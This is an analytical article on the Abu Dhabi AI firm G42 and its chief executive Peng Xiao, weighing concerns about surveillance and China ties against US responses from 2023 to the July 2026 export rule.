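One worry was that G42 might use American technology to help the UAE's security services with surveillance, since Xiao had run a DarkMatter subsidiary and G42 had owned ToTok. Bill Marczak raised this with The Wire China in late 2023, asking whether G42 would use what it received from partners "both for the company and for intelligence purposes".

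American officials also feared that chips, software or data would pass through Abu Dhabi to Beijing, because G42 ran on Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese companies.

G42 can address concerns about its ties to China by removing Chinese hardware and selling its shares in Chinese companies, and outsiders can check that it has done so. Concerns about what Peng Xiao did at Pegasus need a different response, because the company can't undo his past work, though he could explain it.

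Both Pegasus and ToTok had Chinese partners. The Wire China also found that Xiao was vice chairman of HeyGears, a 3D-printing company in Guangzhou in which G42 had invested in 2019. Zhang Xiaoping, who ran G42's two Chinese subsidiaries, had been chief operating officer of Yitu, an AI company that the US government sanctioned in 2019 for allegedly helping China monitor its Uyghur minority. Xiao and G42 did a good deal of business in China, but these records don't show that they passed American technology to anyone there.

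### The New York Times report and Xiao's reply

On 27 November 2023 Mark Mazzetti and Edward Wong reported in The New York Times that the Biden administration was pressing G42 to break with Huawei and other Chinese companies. They cited officials who spoke on background. According to TheBlaze's summary of the article, *Intel officials warn AI firm may give Americans genetic data to China*, two officials described intelligence reports about fears that G42 might be giving genetic data on millions of Americans to Chinese companies or the Chinese government. G42 had worked on COVID-19 testing with BGI, a Chinese genomics company.

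Mazzetti and Wong also disclosed that the CIA had compiled a classified profile of Xiao. Asia Times went further, writing that the agency had opened a file to investigate him. But according to TheBlaze, the profile's conclusions are unclear. Intelligence agencies routinely profile influential foreigners, so the profile shows that the CIA was interested in Xiao but not that it found any wrongdoing.

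In response to questions about China, Talal Al Kaissi, a senior G42 executive, told the Times that the company was working with Microsoft to replace an older supplier whose products included Chinese hardware, and that its operations complied fully with regulations.

Xiao replied two days later at a Fortune conference in Abu Dhabi. Gordon (2023), in *The UAE’s leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*, records him saying that he had not finished reading the article because "something more important happened". He confirmed that he had given up his American citizenship to become an Emirati. He also said that G42 kept its American partners' data safe but lost that kind of control once data or models reached its customers.

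That second point matters more for concerns about surveillance than for concerns about China. G42's subsidiary Presight AI had police forces as customers, so a promise to guard data inside G42's own systems would not cover how the police used Presight's products.

Xiao explained his change of nationality by saying he had answered "a call to action from this nation" when he arrived almost nine years earlier. That puts his arrival around the start of 2015, the year he took over Pegasus and three years before G42 existed. He may have meant only that he wanted to help build an Emirati technology industry. But he came to work at a DarkMatter subsidiary, and Gordon does not quote him on DarkMatter, Pegasus or ToTok.

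### The House committee chairman's letter

Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), raised the matter with Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on 3 January 2024. He asked her department to investigate G42 and consider adding it to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies need a special licence to export to.

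Gallagher's main claim about Xiao was that he operated or had ties to a network of Emirati and Chinese companies that made dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. He wrote that these companies materially supported human rights abuses and "military-civil fusion", China's policy of turning civilian technology to military use. As evidence, he cited documents the committee had reviewed, but he neither named nor attached them. The letter's six footnotes cite five news articles and a report from a Georgetown University research centre.

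His first example was Xiao's leadership of Pegasus, which doesn't fit the claim well because the evidence about DarkMatter concerns spying for the UAE, not for China. Gallagher made the connection through Pegasus Technology Beijing, where The Wire China had found Xiao listed as executive director. The same article reported that the Beijing company's activities were unclear, so it can't support a claim that the company helped the Chinese military. Pegasus's 2017 agreement with Huawei to develop public-safety technology would have been better evidence, but the letter doesn't mention it.

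Gallagher also misdescribed the American case against three former DarkMatter operatives, writing that the State Department had fined them and taken action against the company. The men had agreed with the Justice Department to make the payments, and the State Department's ban applied to them, not to DarkMatter.

The letter's claims about China are better supported by public evidence. In March 2023 Commerce put BGI subsidiaries on the Entity List because of the risk that their work would contribute to government surveillance. Gallagher argued that G42 could give BGI the computing power to analyse the data it had collected, and that Huawei could use G42 to get round export controls. He was also concerned about research ties, because Xiao held a leadership post at an Abu Dhabi AI university that worked with Chinese universities subject to American export restrictions. These arguments are about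 what could happen, and Gallagher did not describe a case in which G42 had diverted American technology.

He named 13 subsidiaries and affiliates alongside G42:

- Four were G42 businesses: G42 Shanghai Investment, the Inception Institute of Artificial Intelligence, Presight AI and Hayat BioTech.
- Four were other companies in China: Pegasus Technology (Beijing), Beijing Qingzi Future Network Technology, Guangzhou HeyGears Technology, and the Beijing company behind YeeCall, whose code ToTok had used.
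- Five had DarkMatter in their names and were in Guangzhou, Hong Kong, Beijing, Shenzhen and Chengdu.

Pax AI is not among them, although G42's website had listed it as a subsidiary four years earlier. The company may no longer have existed under that name. The committee also may not have known that Pegasus had become Pax AI, which would explain why Gallagher still described Pegasus as part of DarkMatter.

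More checking is needed to establish whether the five DarkMatter companies are part of the Emirati contractor. Gallagher gave no shareholding or shared officer connecting them to it, and unrelated companies can have the same name. He also called Song-Chun Zhu, a Chinese AI scientist formerly at the University of California, Los Angeles, one of DarkMatter's lead research collaborators, but did not make clear which DarkMatter he meant.

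On 9 January the committee published a summary, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024). It repeats the claim about Xiao's network and lists three further findings, all about China. It does not mention DarkMatter or Pegasus, so Xiao's surveillance background seems to have mattered to the committee mainly as support for its case about China.

### What the government did instead

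Gallagher gave Raimondo until 2 February 2024 to explain why any company on his list should stay off the Entity List. She is not known to have replied publicly, and Commerce did not blacklist G42.

The department had already chosen another course, which The Wall Street Journal described on 19 July 2026 in a long account of American dealings with G42. Officials had discussed blacklisting the company but decided to try persuasion first, according to *How the CIA decided*, a detailed summary by the Belarusian news site Nasha Niva. In the spring of 2023 a senior Commerce official, Alan Estevez, told Sheikh Tahnoon that the Emirates would have to choose between American and Chinese technology. In June the Americans gave the sheikh a list of demands, including an independent audit to confirm that G42 had broken with its Chinese partners, and he accepted them.

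Estevez later concluded that G42 was keeping its word. Others in the administration doubted it, and the White House asked the CIA for its own assessment. The agency sent Jonny Gannon, a veteran officer, to Abu Dhabi under diplomatic cover. The Jerusalem Post, also reporting the Journal's findings, writes that Gannon examined G42's leadership, including Xiao, as well as its security practices, partnerships and past connections with surveillance businesses.

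NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path* reports that China was Washington's biggest concern, but that Xiao's links to DarkMatter also drew attention in their own right. The reported demands and remedies, however, were all about China.

According to Nasha Niva, Gannon met Xiao many times. Xiao promised that Americans could visit G42's data centres and speak to its staff. When American intelligence found something that contradicted his promises, Gannon quietly told Xiao or the Emirati authorities, and the problem soon disappeared. If the problem was a leftover piece of Chinese equipment, a private warning may have been the quickest way to get it removed. But G42 also learned from the warnings what American intelligence could see, and the published summaries don't make clear whether the company fixed each problem or hid it better.

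By June 2024, seven months after the Times disclosed the CIA profile, Xiao was briefing American officials at Sheikh Tahnoon's house near Washington. He warned them that the Chinese company DeepSeek could soon threaten America's lead in AI. The officials argued in front of him about whether to believe the warning. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 made it seem more credible.

Gannon's biography at the Middle East Institute confirms that he spent more than 26 years in intelligence and retired from the CIA in the summer of 2025. He now consults for American businesses in the Emirates. The details of his mission still depend on the Journal's reporting.

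Nasha Niva writes in its summary that DarkMatter closed in 2019 and that Xiao then founded G42 "on its basis". This conflicts with earlier evidence that G42 dates from 2018 and that DarkMatter still existed in early 2020. The claim would be the most direct yet that G42 succeeded DarkMatter, but Nasha Niva may have condensed a more careful passage in the original. Its summary provides no new documents on Pax AI's history.

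### G42's break with China and the Microsoft deal

G42 did make visible changes. It removed Huawei equipment worth $150 million, according to Nasha Niva, and in February 2024 it said it had sold its investments in China. The Wire China reported that 42X, a $10 billion fund G42 set up in 2023, had bought a $100 million stake in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

The sale is open to more doubt than the removal of the equipment. *American National Security for Sale*, a 2026 report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee, cited a July 2024 Bloomberg article on how Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over G42's China fund. The report suggested that G42 was trying to obscure its ties to Beijing. A transfer of that kind would take the shares off G42's books but leave them with an Abu Dhabi firm.

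In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The Jerusalem Post reports that the deal included a binding security framework, developed by the companies in consultation with the US and UAE governments. The deal gave an American company a financial stake in G42's conduct and insight into its decisions. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, still asked the Biden administration to investigate the investment because of the UAE's ties to China, according to a later Senate speech in the Congressional Record (2026).

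Removing Huawei's equipment reduced the risk of leaks to China, as did selling the Chinese shares, if the sale was genuine. Neither step addressed what Pegasus did for Emirati agencies or whether Pax AI handled ToTok's data. The Microsoft framework could also limit surveillance if it restricts what G42's customers may do with American AI, but it would apply only to future conduct, and Smith joined the board more than four years after the ToTok affair.

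When G42 had the chance to address the surveillance question, it did so in general terms. The Wire China's article discussed Pegasus, DarkMatter and ToTok, and in its statement for the article G42 referred to "responsible AI solutions" and satisfied customers. Neither G42 nor Xiao has published the details that would answer the question: what Pax AI did, which agencies it served and what happened to its data.

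### Chips and World Liberty Financial

The Trump administration gave G42 much greater access to American technology. In May 2025 the US and the UAE announced a preliminary agreement that, according to Senate Banking Democrats, would allow the UAE 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the first large batch, 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

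Xiao called the approval "a defining moment" in a statement that TradeArabia carried. G42 said it would run the chips under its Regulated Technology Environment, compliance rules it had designed to meet Commerce's guidelines. Two months later, the White House adviser David Sacks appeared with Xiao at an event. Sacks called G42 a critical partner, according to AAP's press release *U.S. AI Advisor Sacks Highlights UAE and G42 as Critical Partners*.

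By then Xiao's critics had a new concern, his ties to the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, World Liberty Financial. Four days before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, an entity associated with Sheikh Tahnoon reportedly paid $500 million for 49 percent of the company. Xiao and G42's general counsel, Martin Edelman, then joined its board. Xiao was therefore a director while Trump's administration was deciding which chips G42 could buy. This is a clear conflict of interest, but the Senate staff wrote only that it raised the possibility of "pay to play", and the order of events alone doesn't prove that the investment got G42 the chips.

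The staff report is less careful about Xiao's past. It calls him "shadowy" and states that he "previously ran" a social media app that American intelligence had identified as a spying tool, an unmistakable reference to ToTok. The Wire China had written only that he was involved in its creation. The report's footnote cites the 2023 Times article, in which Mazzetti and Wong wrote that Xiao ran Pax AI, so the staff may have confused the company with the app. The passage mentions neither Pax AI nor DarkMatter, and so leaves out the better-documented part of his record. (Pax Silica, a State Department supply-chain programme that appears elsewhere in the report, has no connection with Pax AI.)

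The staff also wrote that American intelligence had reportedly caught G42 providing US technology that China used to improve its missiles. That would be a far more serious charge than business ties with Huawei. However, the headline of the Financial Times article they cite refers to "UAE technology", and American export controls might not cover technology that G42 had developed itself.

### The export rule of July 2026

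On 10 July 2026 Commerce went further and let G42 and its subsidiary Core42 receive advanced AI chips without individual licences. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), also moved the UAE into a group of countries with easier access to sensitive American exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the change in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), citing the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its commitment to preventing the diversion of American technology.

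Those reasons concern the UAE as an ally and the risk of leaks to third countries, not surveillance by the Emirati state. The rule lets UAE government agencies buy the same chips without a licence, with no stated exception for the intelligence services. Unlike G42, the agencies can also receive items that the United States controls for "crime control" reasons. American restrictions on particular end uses and end users still apply to all of them.

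G42's approval expires on 6 April 2027, and if G42 and Core42 have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply to keep it. This deadline may help explain the possible sale of shares to American investors, which Al Bayan linked to the UAE's new export status. Becoming an American company would bring G42 more firmly under American law, but Sheikh Tahnoon could remain its controlling shareholder and Xiao its chief executive.

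Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected on the day of the announcement. In *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), which the committee published, she linked G42's new access to the World Liberty investment. An August letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, also published by the committee, quotes a report that intercepted communications had shown China planning to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology and AI algorithms. If the report is right, the intercepts are evidence of what China wanted, but they don't show that Xiao or anyone else at G42 had agreed to help.

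The July rule set no condition on who runs G42, and in late October Abigael still described Xiao as its chief.
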